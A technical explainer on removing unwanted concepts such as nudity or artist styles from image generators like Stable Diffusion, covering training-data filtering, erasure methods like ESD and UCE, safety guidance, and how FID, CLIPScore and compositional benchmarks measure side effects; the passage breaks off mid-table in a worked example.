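# Concept erasure and safety guidance in image generators: lost image quality, false refusals and the cost of retrofitting

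## How an image generator is made to avoid a concept, and how the cost is measured

Developers of text-to-image generators often want to keep certain things out of the pictures, such as nudity, gore, the face of a real person or a copyrighted cartoon character. Several techniques do this, but most of them also change pictures that nobody wanted to change. *Erasure or Erosion* (Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released generator from 2022, from which various methods had removed nudity. Given the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog", the original model draws both objects. Some of the copies left one out, and some put a colour on the wrong one.

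Researchers measure the side effects of a defence by comparing the modified generator with the unmodified one, called the base model. Most controlled measurements use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or the very similar 1.5 as the base model. Both are old, so the results are better evidence of how defences go wrong than of how much they would degrade a current generator.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step, a network called the denoiser estimates which part of the current noisy array is noise, and the program subtracts a fraction of that estimate. This often takes 50 steps. To train the denoiser, developers add a known amount of noise to a real image and adjust the network's weights (its learned numbers) until its estimate is close to what they added. Stable Diffusion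 does all of this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

The prompt enters through a second network, the text encoder, which turns each word or fragment of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors reach the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. There, every patch of the unfinished picture produces a query vector, every word of the prompt supplies a key and a value, and the layer computes

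output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Each patch compares its query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and receives the corresponding mixture of values. Patches that are turning into a banana should draw heavily on "green" and hardly at all on "brown". When they don't, the colours swap. Within a layer, one pair of matrices makes the keys and values for every word of every prompt, so an edit that disables one word can bend others. Koma and colleagues offer this sharing as the reason why removing nudity could disturb a banana.

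On its own, the denoiser follows a prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, developers blank out the caption for a random share of the images, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. When someone requests a picture, the program runs both versions at each step and exaggerates the difference:

prediction = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional)

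The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula returns the prediction made with the prompt. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical range of up to 20, and 7.5 is a common setting for Stable Diffusion. Suppose that for one number in the array the unconditional prediction is 0.20 and the conditional one is 0.30. Guidance at 7.5 then gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, so the prompt shifts the prediction by 0.75 instead of 0.10. Guidance amplifies mistakes in the same way. If a safety edit shifts only the conditional prediction, guidance multiplies that shift by 7.5 too.

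### Four places to intervene

Developers can change the training data, the weights or the generation process, or they can act outside the model. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) and *AEGIS* (2026) use the same four categories.

Developers can filter the data before training by running a detector over the image collection and dropping whatever it flags. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models chose not to filter. They trained on 2.32 billion captioned images, according to Schramowski and colleagues, and kept those that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate. Filtering is only as accurate as the detector, and applying it to a finished model means retraining from scratch.

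Concept erasure, also known as unlearning, changes the weights of a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen concept. Some methods resume training with a new objective. Others calculate new cross-attention matrices from a formula. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, which adjusts only the text encoder and freezes the denoiser. The model will still draw something when a prompt contains the unwanted word, so many methods map that word to something else, such as an empty prompt or a related concept.

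Safety guidance leaves the model's weights unchanged and acts while the image is being generated. Safe Latent Diffusion, the main example, adds a third prediction to the guidance formula, based on a text description of unwanted content, and uses it to steer the image away from that content. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes other methods of this kind that alter the prompt's vectors before they reach the denoiser.

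External filters are separate classifiers that block prompts before generation or images afterward. The standard Stable Diffusion software includes one, a "safety checker" that withholds finished images it flags.

Data filtering and concept erasure work through training, so their effects are in the weights and carry over to any copy of the model. Safety guidance and external filters are code around an unchanged model, and whoever runs the model can leave that code out. Schramowski and colleagues found that a public website offering Stable Diffusion returned images for prompts whose results the safety checker withholds. Safety guidance still belongs in the comparison because it is the usual alternative to erasure and researchers test both in the same way.

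### What can happen to a harmless request

The most obvious side effect of making a generator avoid a concept is worse images, which may be blurry, distorted or less varied. The generator may also follow the prompt less closely, producing pictures that look fine but lack things named in the prompt.

Over-erasure is the loss of harmless concepts along with the target. In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erase "cat" and synonyms such as "kitten", then request tigers and cheetahs and use a classifier to check whether each picture shows the right animal. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) take the 100 dictionary words closest to each erased concept according to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They generate ten pictures of each word and count how many show the right thing. They also check whether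 prompts that contain the erased concept still produce everything else requested. For example, if Pikachu has been erased, a request for Pikachu on a park bench should still produce the bench.

The last two costs concern what a single user receives. A false refusal occurs when a harmless request returns no image or a blacked-out one. A silent substitution occurs when a harmless request returns an ordinary-looking picture with some requested content missing or replaced and no notice of the change, as with the banana without its dog.

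An erased model almost never refuses openly. Its denoiser turns noise into a picture no matter which vectors it receives, and no step in the process can return an error message. Amara and colleagues found that two of the five erasure methods they tested, Receler and MACE, frequently produced images unrelated to the prompt. In a count of refusals, each of those images would be recorded as a success, while a block by an external filter on the same request would be recorded as a failure. Refusal rates can therefore make an erased model look better than a filtered one even if its users get what they asked for less often.

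Erasure itself is usually tested on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 real user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected because they tend to yield unwanted images. Researchers run all or some of the prompts through a defended model and count the unwanted images it still produces. Koma and colleagues point out that a model that returned only black images would therefore get a perfect score. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) partly addresses this by also counting pictures with no recognizable person in them. On one set of prompts for nude images, RECE, a method that edits the model's weights, produced no nudity, but 45.6% of its pictures contained no recognizable person.

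The nudity test in *Empty SPACE* (2026) uses 142 of the I2P prompts, and the one by Koma and colleagues uses 200, so percentages "on I2P" may refer to different prompts.

### What the scores can and cannot detect

Suppose someone asks for "two red cups on a table" and the model returns a sharp, well-lit photograph of one blue cup on a table.

The most common measure of image quality, Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, has no means of catching this. To compute it, researchers pass a large set of generated images and a set of reference images, usually real photographs, through Inception-v3, an older image-recognition network. The network describes each image by 2,048 numbers. The researchers then summarise each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those numbers and calculate

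FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means that the two sets of images resemble each other more. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so a model can keep a good FID while it gets worse at following instructions. For example, a model asked for two red cups might draw one blue cup that looks just as much like a photograph.

CLIPScore measures how closely a picture matches its prompt. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which some papers multiply by 100. Our picture would probably score well because it has a cup and a table in it. One vector for a whole image holds little information about which attribute belongs where, as *RA-ClipScore* (2026) explains in more detail. CLIP also tends to match pictures and sentences as unordered collections of concepts, as described in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally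 but not Uni-modally* (2025). In an experiment from *When are Lemons Purple* (2022), "A man is walking into the room" and "A room is walking into the man" received almost the same CLIPScore. CLIP is also unreliable on counting and negation, according to studies reviewed in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025). Yousaf and colleagues show cases in which an erased model drew the wrong number of vases, or a bird without its yellow beak, and CLIPScore rated the wrong picture above the base model's correct one.

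Compositional tests check each part of a picture against the prompt. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) does this with object detectors and a colour check, using 553 prompts. If a prompt asks for two cups and the picture shows one cup in the wrong colour, the picture fails. T2I-CompBench++ scores eight categories, including colour, texture, spatial layout and number. TIFA instead uses questions about the picture, such as whether there are cups, how many there are and what colour they are. It has 4,081 prompts with 25,829 questions, and the score is the share that a question-answering model answers correctly from the picture alone. The picture of one cup would score one out of three on these questions.

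These tests have limits. Stable Diffusion 1.4 does so poorly on some tasks that its scores have little room to fall. When Koma and colleagues ran GenEval, the model put objects in the requested position 3.3% of the time, and Yousaf and colleagues left that category out for this reason. For TIFA, Yousaf and colleagues replaced the original question-answering model with a newer one, so their scores may not match older ones.

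Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GenEval 2* that a fixed automatic judge becomes less reliable as image models improve. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow complex prompts, includes an audit of 227 of the method's images that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them to be right. A drop of a few points on GenEval is therefore harder to interpret for a 2026 model than for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

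### FID values from different papers

An FID value means little outside the experiment that produced it. The table shows results for MACE, a method that changes the model's weights, from three sets of tests that all use prompts from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The figure from Moon and colleagues is averaged over three kinds of unsafe content, and the other two figures concern only nudity.

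| Test | Base model | Images | FID of base model | FID after MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30,000 | 13.20 | 22.15 |
| Koma and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 | 17.87 | 18.82 |
| Yousaf and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 | 17.23 | 24.87 |

MACE has a better FID in the second row than in the first, although its base model's FID is more than four points worse there. Sample size probably explains much of the difference between the base scores. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that a finite sample biases FID by an amount that varies between models, so even using a fixed number of images does not fully remove the bias. Programs that resize images in slightly different ways can also produce very different scores, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*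 (2021) recounts.

Subtracting the base model's FID does not make results from different teams fully comparable. The last two rows share a base model, a sample size and a source of prompts, yet MACE raises FID by about one point in one and nearly eight in the other. Different MACE settings may explain the difference. The safest comparison is between methods that one team ran side by side.

Papers may also use different kinds of reference images. Some measure the distance from real photographs, others the distance from the base model's own output, where an unchanged model would score zero. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* uses the second measure and reports 11.45 for Unified Concept Editing, another weight-changing method. That is lower than the score of any base model in the table, but it measures how much the pictures changed, for better or worse. Moon and colleagues report both distances,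 averaged over all 33 concepts in their benchmark. MACE barely changed the distance from photographs (13.31, against 13.20 for the base model), while Safe Latent Diffusion raised it to 16.20. Yet their distances from the base model's own pictures were about the same, at 4.56 for MACE and 4.48 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

Even a careful comparison against photographs can mislead. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) raised the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50, which generally improved the pictures according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. FID also improved when measured against two collections of faces, but it got worse against COCO. With such a varied reference set, FID tracked the variety of the generated pictures more closely than the quality of each one. Most erasure papers use COCO,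 so a change of a point or so in either direction is weak evidence of whether a defence has harmed the images.

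## Stable Diffusion 2 and 3: filtering the training images

Filtering the training data looks like the cleanest of the four defences, because a concept the generator was never trained on does not have to be removed later. The best-known attempt is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022. Unlike the developers of the earlier versions, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training set, and users soon complained about the result.

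### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

Fortune (2022) reported that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made noticeably better pictures than its predecessors, but that Stability had made nudity and celebrities harder to generate and users could no longer request a particular artist's style. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, told critics that people who wanted adult content could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own images). He also said that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both adult content and pictures of children. Image generators can combine things they learned from separate pictures, so a developer worried about sexual images of children has to leave at least one of the two out of the training data.

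Two weeks after the release, Stability AI described the side effects of filtering in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). It had screened the images with a detector made by LAION, the organisation that assembled the dataset. The company wrote that the new training set improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, Stability loosened the filter so that it flagged fewer harmless images, then continued training 2.0 on the larger set. It reported better anatomy and hands.

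LAION's detector gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. According to the model cards published with the weights, Stability set the cut-off at 0.1 for 2.0 and raised it to 0.98 in the last stage of training 2.1. A cut-off of 0.1 removes even images that the detector rates as only slightly likely to be unsafe, and a photograph of someone in swimwear is more likely to be removed than a photograph of a cathedral.

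It is hard to say how much of version 2.0's trouble generating people came from the filter, because the text encoder also changed after version 1.5. The new encoder probably explains the complaint about artists, since The Decoder reported that Stability had not singled out their work for removal. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 share an encoder, but Stability listed more data and more training among their differences, along with the looser filter. Stability AI warned in the model card for 2.1 that faces and people might not be generated properly, but the cards for the unfiltered first versions carried the same warning. Stability's diagnosis is plausible, and the company knew its own data, but it published no experiment that isolates the filter's effect.

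### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

The evidence is thinner for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which Stability released in June 2024. Users quickly shared pictures of people with missing, fused or misplaced limbs, most famously of women lying on grass. Many blamed the filtering, partly because they remembered version 2.0. Stability's researchers had written in their paper on the model family that they used detectors to remove explicit images before training.

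The users' explanation is therefore possible but unconfirmed. Too little training, or safety adjustments after the main training run, could produce the same pictures. When Stability released version 3.5 in October 2024, it admitted that Medium had fallen short of the company's standards and its users' expectations, but it did not say that filtering was the reason. Nobody has published a copy of Medium trained without the filter, which would be needed to settle the question.

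### DALL-E 2: fewer women after filtering

OpenAI did make that kind of comparison in 2022, for its generator DALL-E 2. It trained classifiers to recognise graphic violence and sexual content and set them to catch as much as possible, accepting many false alarms. They removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy. To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data.

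The filtered copy produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended, but it also generated fewer images of women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, and the filtered copy generated men almost exclusively. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. It suggested that the dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers may have learned a bias of their own. OpenAI repeated that explanation in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

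Its remedy was to make some of the remaining images count for more. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, two thirds of what remains is cats. Doubling the training loss on every dog picture (the error that training tries to reduce) has the same effect as showing each one twice, which restores the balance. For real data, where nobody has a list of the affected categories, the procedure was as follows:

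1. Draw images at random, in equal numbers, from the original dataset and the filtered one.
2. Train a classifier to guess which of the two datasets an image came from.
3. Turn the guess into a weight for each image x in the filtered set: w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x). If the classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
4. Multiply the training loss for each image by its weight.

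The weight estimates how much more common that broad kind of picture was before filtering. This works only if the classifier is fairly weak, and OpenAI used a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model. A classifier strong enough to reproduce the filter would give every remaining image about the same weight, because they all passed the filter. The weaker one detects only broad changes, such as pictures of women becoming rarer.

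OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the known problem prompts. Filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent in the training captions and "man" 6% less frequent. After weighting, "woman" was down only 1% and "man" was up 1%. (OpenAI lists the two words in the opposite order, but the earlier figures show which is which.) OpenAI gives no matching count for generated pictures. Reweighting makes the model see the remaining pictures of women more often, but it cannot help with any kind of picture that the filter removed entirely.

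### How much unwanted content remains

Schramowski and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 with and without their method, Safe Latent Diffusion, and compared it with the unfiltered version 1.4. The table gives the share of images that their classifiers flagged. For the last row, they used prompts of the form "[country] body" for 50 countries and counted only explicit nudity.

| Prompts | 1.4 | 2.0 (filtered) | 1.4 with guidance | 2.0 with guidance |
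|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual content | 35% | 29% | 6% | 5% |
| I2P, all categories | 39% | 40% | 9% | 10% |
| "[country] body" | 36% | 12% | 9% | 6% |

Filtering cut nudity by two thirds on the "body" prompts, but only modestly on the sexual prompts, and it made no difference across I2P as a whole. The overall result is unsurprising because Stability filtered for sexual content, while I2P also covers hate, violence and self-harm. On both nudity tests, filtering and guidance together did better than either alone, though by only one point on the sexual prompts. The team estimates that its classifiers wrongly flag about as many images as remain flagged under the strongest guidance setting, so one-point gaps mean little.

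*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that version 2.1, which had a looser filter, also produced nudity on I2P prompts.

Part of the reason may be that Stability filtered only the denoiser's training images. The text encoder had already been trained on data that had not gone through the filter, so it could still turn sexual words into distinctive vectors.

Schramowski and colleagues nevertheless advise against removing all such images from the training data. Safety guidance uses what the model has learned about nudity to steer away from it, and they consider it reasonable to assume that a model trained without any nudity would lack this knowledge. Their results neither confirm nor refute the assumption, because guidance worked well on 2.0, which had clearly kept some knowledge of nudity. They argue for more balanced datasets instead, but concede that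 building them would take a great deal of manual work.

### Matched models from 2025 and 2026

The Stable Diffusion versions differ in too many ways to show what filtering alone does. More recent experiments train the same model several times and change only the data.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about eight million images, all made by other generators and most with high-quality captions. They varied the share of unsafe training images from 0% to 9.6%. Each model made 10,000 pictures, 9,000 from prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content. The share of unsafe pictures was 16.6% with no unsafe training images, 20.6% at the dataset's natural level of 1.2%, and 26.4% at 9.6%. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe for every model.

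The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When the same 96,000 unsafe images were mixed into eight million images, 20.6% of the output was unsafe, compared with 26.2% when they were mixed into one million. Filtering had the strongest effect on sexual content and nudity, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model must see examples of nudity to draw it well, but that humiliation depends more on the context of a scene. They also tested 17 openly released generators from October 2022 to early 2026. Unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year, but nudity stayed flat, which is consistent with developers filtering sexual images and little else.

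The result that counts most against this defence is the 16.6% rate that remains after complete filtering. To test whether the detector had missed some images, the team kept only images that four separate detectors all classified as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to ignore unsafe meanings, lowered the rate to 9.6%, which supports the suspicion about the unfiltered encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.0. However, removing the "unsafe" direction from the original encoder's vectors did not help. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the denoiser combines harmless parts into unsafe scenes.

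Filtering the training images caused no measurable loss of quality. FID was 28.1 for the model trained on fully filtered data and 27.9 for the one trained on the natural mix, and CLIPScore and ImageReward barely changed. This is encouraging, but the filter removed only about one image in 80, and none of these scores is a test of how well the model combines concepts.

Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, removed far more images and did find that filtering made the model worse. They started with CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million captioned web images, and removed 11 categories that made up about 38% of it. Some were restricted for safety or copyright reasons (such as weapons), and five were harmless, included to test whether the method works for any concept. When asked directly for a restricted concept, the model trained on the full dataset produced it 56.42%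 of the time, and the filtered model did so 5.87% of the time. On DPG-Bench, which tests how well a model follows long, detailed prompts, the filtered model scored 79.30, compared with 84.21 for the unfiltered one. The team had removed prompts about restricted concepts from the test, so the difference measures how much worse the filtered model was at following other prompts.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues explain the loss by noting that most unsafe pictures also contain harmless content. A model can learn about shadows, sand and camera angles from a photograph of a rifle on sand. An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, supports this explanation. They kept only the dog classes as safe, then asked for dogs made of materials such as bronze, which are common in the other classes but rare among dogs. The model trained only on dogs did worst. The team does not report a run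 on a random 62% of CC12M, so some of the loss on that dataset may still come from training on fewer images.

Filtering for technical quality can also do this kind of damage. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two matched training runs, one of which had an extra filter for flaws such as low resolution, extreme brightness and watermarks. With the filter, the DPG-Bench score barely changed, but GenEval fell from 0.648 to 0.624 and a score for rendering text inside images fell from 0.52 to 0.12. Each result comes from one training run. The developers dropped the filter and described such flaws in the captions instead.

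Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied the effect of filtering on neighbouring concepts. They made the opposite choice to Stability's and filtered out pictures of children, then trained models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1 on two datasets. The detector with the highest detection rate found 93.9% of the children in a test set of pictures of people, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. Applied to CC3M, a general collection of web images, it removed 27.2% of the dataset, although only about 7% of the images show children. Filtering gave limited protection for models that users can only prompt and none for models whose weights are public.

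An overall quality score showed no significant change in most comparisons, so the team tested single-word prompts. On LAION-Face, a collection of pictures that contain faces, the filtered model had more trouble drawing a playground. The filtered CC3M model did not have this problem, probably because enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained in that dataset. On both datasets, people judged the women in the filtered models' pictures of a "mother" to be older, and on LAION-Face the filtered model was more likely to produce a painting-like image for "woman" or "mother". Filtering with a more precise detector removed some of these effects but introduced others, such as fewer playgrounds on CC3M.

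### Why filtering cannot be added afterwards

Training adjusts the same weights after every batch of images and keeps no record of what any one image contributed. Deleting an image from the dataset later therefore does not change the finished model, and the developer has to retrain from scratch to remove its influence.

Further training on clean images is no substitute for filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on a small set of attractive pictures that all four detectors classified as safe, and unsafe output rose for every model. For the fully filtered model it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because fine-tuning made its pictures more realistic in general. Later fine-tuning can therefore also reduce the benefit of filtering.

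Sundara Rajan and colleagues' method keeps the useful part of unsafe images, but it too must be in place from the start of training. They split the attention layers into branches and use a language model to split each caption. For the rifle, one branch receives "An assault rifle" and a shared branch receives "A dark object resting on sand". After training, they delete the branch that learned about rifles. On CC12M this recovered more than half of the lost DPG-Bench points, bringing the score to 82.31, though the model still drew restricted concepts 13.29% of the time.

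When they tried the same thing on a model already trained on all the data, replacing its attention layers and retraining it on that data, the separation was worse. A classifier no longer recognised the restricted classes in its pictures. But by one measure, the model could still reproduce 54% of the variety in real photographs of those classes, against 22% for the version built with branches from the beginning. They suspect that the remaining old layers helped the new ones relearn the restricted classes.

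Retraining from scratch on filtered images takes a lot of computation even before training begins. Creţu and colleagues needed eight data-centre GPUs for nine days to label 34.3 million images. At that rate, labelling the 2.32 billion images behind the first Stable Diffusion would take one GPU about 13 years. Adding images later is much easier than taking them away, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for filtering too much rather than too little. Stability added images back for version 2.1, which took about two weeks to release.

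## Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing: two ways to change the weights

Because retraining on filtered images costs so much, researchers looked for ways to remove a concept from a model that is already trained. Two methods from 2023 influenced much of the later work. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) briefly fine-tunes the denoiser, using a frozen copy of the base model as its teacher. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention matrices with a formula. Both need only the name of the unwanted concept, not pictures of it. Researchers still often compare newer methods with ESD, for example in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

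### ESD: training against the base model's prediction

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, begin with the images that the edited model should make less often. Write P*(x) for the probability that the base model produces image x, and P*(c|x) for the probability, according to the same model, that concept c describes x. They want an edited model with

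P(x) ∝ P*(x) / P*(c|x)^η

The better an image matches the concept, the rarer it becomes relative to other images, and η (eta) sets how steeply. A diffusion model never calculates these probabilities, but its noise prediction corresponds to the gradient of their logarithm. Taking logarithms, applying Bayes' rule and replacing gradients with predictions turns the formula into a training target:

target = ε*(x, t) − η × [ε*(x, c, t) − ε*(x, t)]

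ε* is the frozen model's noise prediction, x is now a noisy image at step t, and a prediction without c uses an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of the difference in brackets, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it.

To erase the style of Van Gogh, one training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random step t. Starting from noise, run the model under edit with the prompt "Van Gogh" as far as that step, which gives a half-finished picture x.
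2. Run the frozen model on x twice, with the prompt "Van Gogh" and with an empty prompt.
3. Combine the two predictions into the target.
4. Run the model under edit on x with the prompt "Van Gogh", measure the squared difference between its prediction and the target, and adjust its weights slightly to shrink that difference.

Training repeats this step 1,000 times, with one picture each time. Suppose that for one number in the array the frozen model predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At η = 1 the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, and at η = 3 it is −0.10. Guidance then widens the gap between the edited and frozen models. If the edited model has learned the target of 0.10 and still predicts 0.20 without the prompt, guidance at 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, where the frozen model would have given 0.95.

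This loss covers only the prompt for the erased concept. *CRCE* (2025) identifies ESD's failure to account for other concepts, related or unrelated, as its key limitation. A training step that changes the output for "Van Gogh" may also change the output for "Monet", and nothing in the training corrects this. The target also moves the model away from the concept without specifying what should replace it. According to *All but One* (2023), ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated.

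### Which layers to train

ESD has two main variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the layers outside cross-attention. Gandikota and colleagues illustrate the difference with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which has the word "car" in its prompt. Self-attention layers, where patches of the picture exchange information, contribute to the car's features in both pictures, while cross-attention layers contribute only when the prompt contains "car".

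ESD-x therefore acts mostly on prompts that name the concept. In the team's tests, erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x had almost no effect on other artists' styles, while ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from images in those styles. ESD-u's wider effect is an advantage for nudity, because many I2P prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) tests both variants on the whole I2P set. At its most sensitive setting, a nudity detector flagged 16.7% of images from the base model, 10.3% after ESD-x and 5.3% after ESD-u.

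*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) notes that training beyond the cross-attention layers can significantly degrade the remaining concepts, and for that reason mainly uses ESD-x, the variant that trains only those layers. A result for "ESD" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variant was used. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for flow-matching models, newer generators that predict a velocity instead of noise.

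### Quality figures in the ESD paper

To check whether a model with nudity erased could still draw other things, Gandikota and colleagues generated 30,000 images from COCO captions. ESD-u improved FID from Stable Diffusion 1.4's 14.50 to 13.68 at η = 1, but worsened it to 17.27 at η = 3. They suggest that the improvement came from COCO being a curated dataset without nudity. CLIPScore fell only slightly, from 0.1592 to 0.1585 at η = 1 and 0.1586 at η = 3. This small change means little, because the real photographs scored only 0.1561 against their own captions, lower than any of the generators.

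"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" also tested object erasure on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. It used ten ESD-u models, each trained to erase one class, generated 500 images per class and counted how many an image classifier recognised. On average, erasure cut recognition of the targeted class from 78.2% to 12.6%, but it also cut recognition of the other nine classes from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" did the most harm to the other classes, lowering their recognition from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" lowered recognition of churches only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and in some pictures the crosses had gone but the building remained.

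Raising η erases more but does much more damage. The team tested three models with nudity erased on pictures of the same ten classes:

| η | Reduction in nude images | Drop in recognition of ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest setting to the strongest removes another 9% of the original nude images but does almost five times as much damage to images of golf balls and chain saws.

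Thirteen participants judged how well ESD-x erased artistic styles. They looked at five real works by an artist and one further image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The base model's imitations averaged 3.21, close to the 3.16 for real works by a similar artist. The average fell to 1.12 when ESD-x had erased that artist and to 2.92 when it had erased a different one. This suggests that erasing one style did little damage to others, though the panel was small.

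The paper concedes that erasing large concepts, such as whole object classes, can force a choice between complete removal and interference with other concepts.

### UCE: solving for new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the matrices that turn word vectors into keys and values in cross-attention. The aim is for an unwanted word to produce the keys and values of some other word. For an artist's name the replacement is "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The new matrix W should minimise

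Σ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. Each has a word vector cᵢ and a desired output vᵢ*, which is the old matrix applied to the replacement word. The second sum runs over a list of concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay as they were. An expression of this kind is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

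W = (Σ vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the vectors on the two lists together span the whole space of word vectors. To guarantee this, Unified Concept Editing adds every coordinate axis to the preserved list. If that list contains only those axes, the formula reduces to an earlier editing method called TIME, which limits change equally in all directions. An edit with TIME can therefore affect other concepts. For instance, an edit that makes pictures of doctors more often female might do the same to teachers. Listing "teacher" as a preserved concept makes the formula specifically limit changes to it.

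UCE is fast because it doesn't generate any images while it edits. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as applicable to any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections. MACE builds on UCE by training a small adapter for each concept and merging the adapters with a similar formula. *Empty SPACE* solves a version of the UCE problem in repeated steps that produce a matrix with many zeros.

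### A worked example with overlapping concepts

Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives each word a vector of 768 numbers. Suppose that it had only two, that the old matrix were the identity (so that every word came out unchanged), and that three words had these invented vectors:

- "nudity" = (1, 0), the target, which the edit should send to (0, 0)
- "landscape" = (0, 1), a concept on the preserved list
- "woman" = (0.8, 0.6), a concept that nobody has listed

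The target contributes nothing to the first bracket of the formula, because its desired output is zero. "Landscape" contributes [[0,0],[0,1]]. The second bracket is [[1,0],[0,0]] + [[0,0],[0,1]], the identity, so its inverse is the identity too. The new matrix is

W = [[0,0],[0,1]]

This meets both instructions exactly, since the target vanishes and "landscape" stays at (0, 1). But "woman" loses its whole first component and becomes (0, 0.6).

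The obvious repair is to add "woman" to the preserved list. Its vector multiplied by itself gives [[0.64,0.48],[0.48,0.36]], which goes into both brackets:

W = [[0.64,0.48],[0.48,1.36]] × [[1.64,0.48],[0.48,1.36]]⁻¹ = [[0.32,0.24],[0,1]]

The table compares the two edits.

| Word | Before | "Landscape" preserved | "Landscape" and "woman" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| nudity | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.32, 0) |
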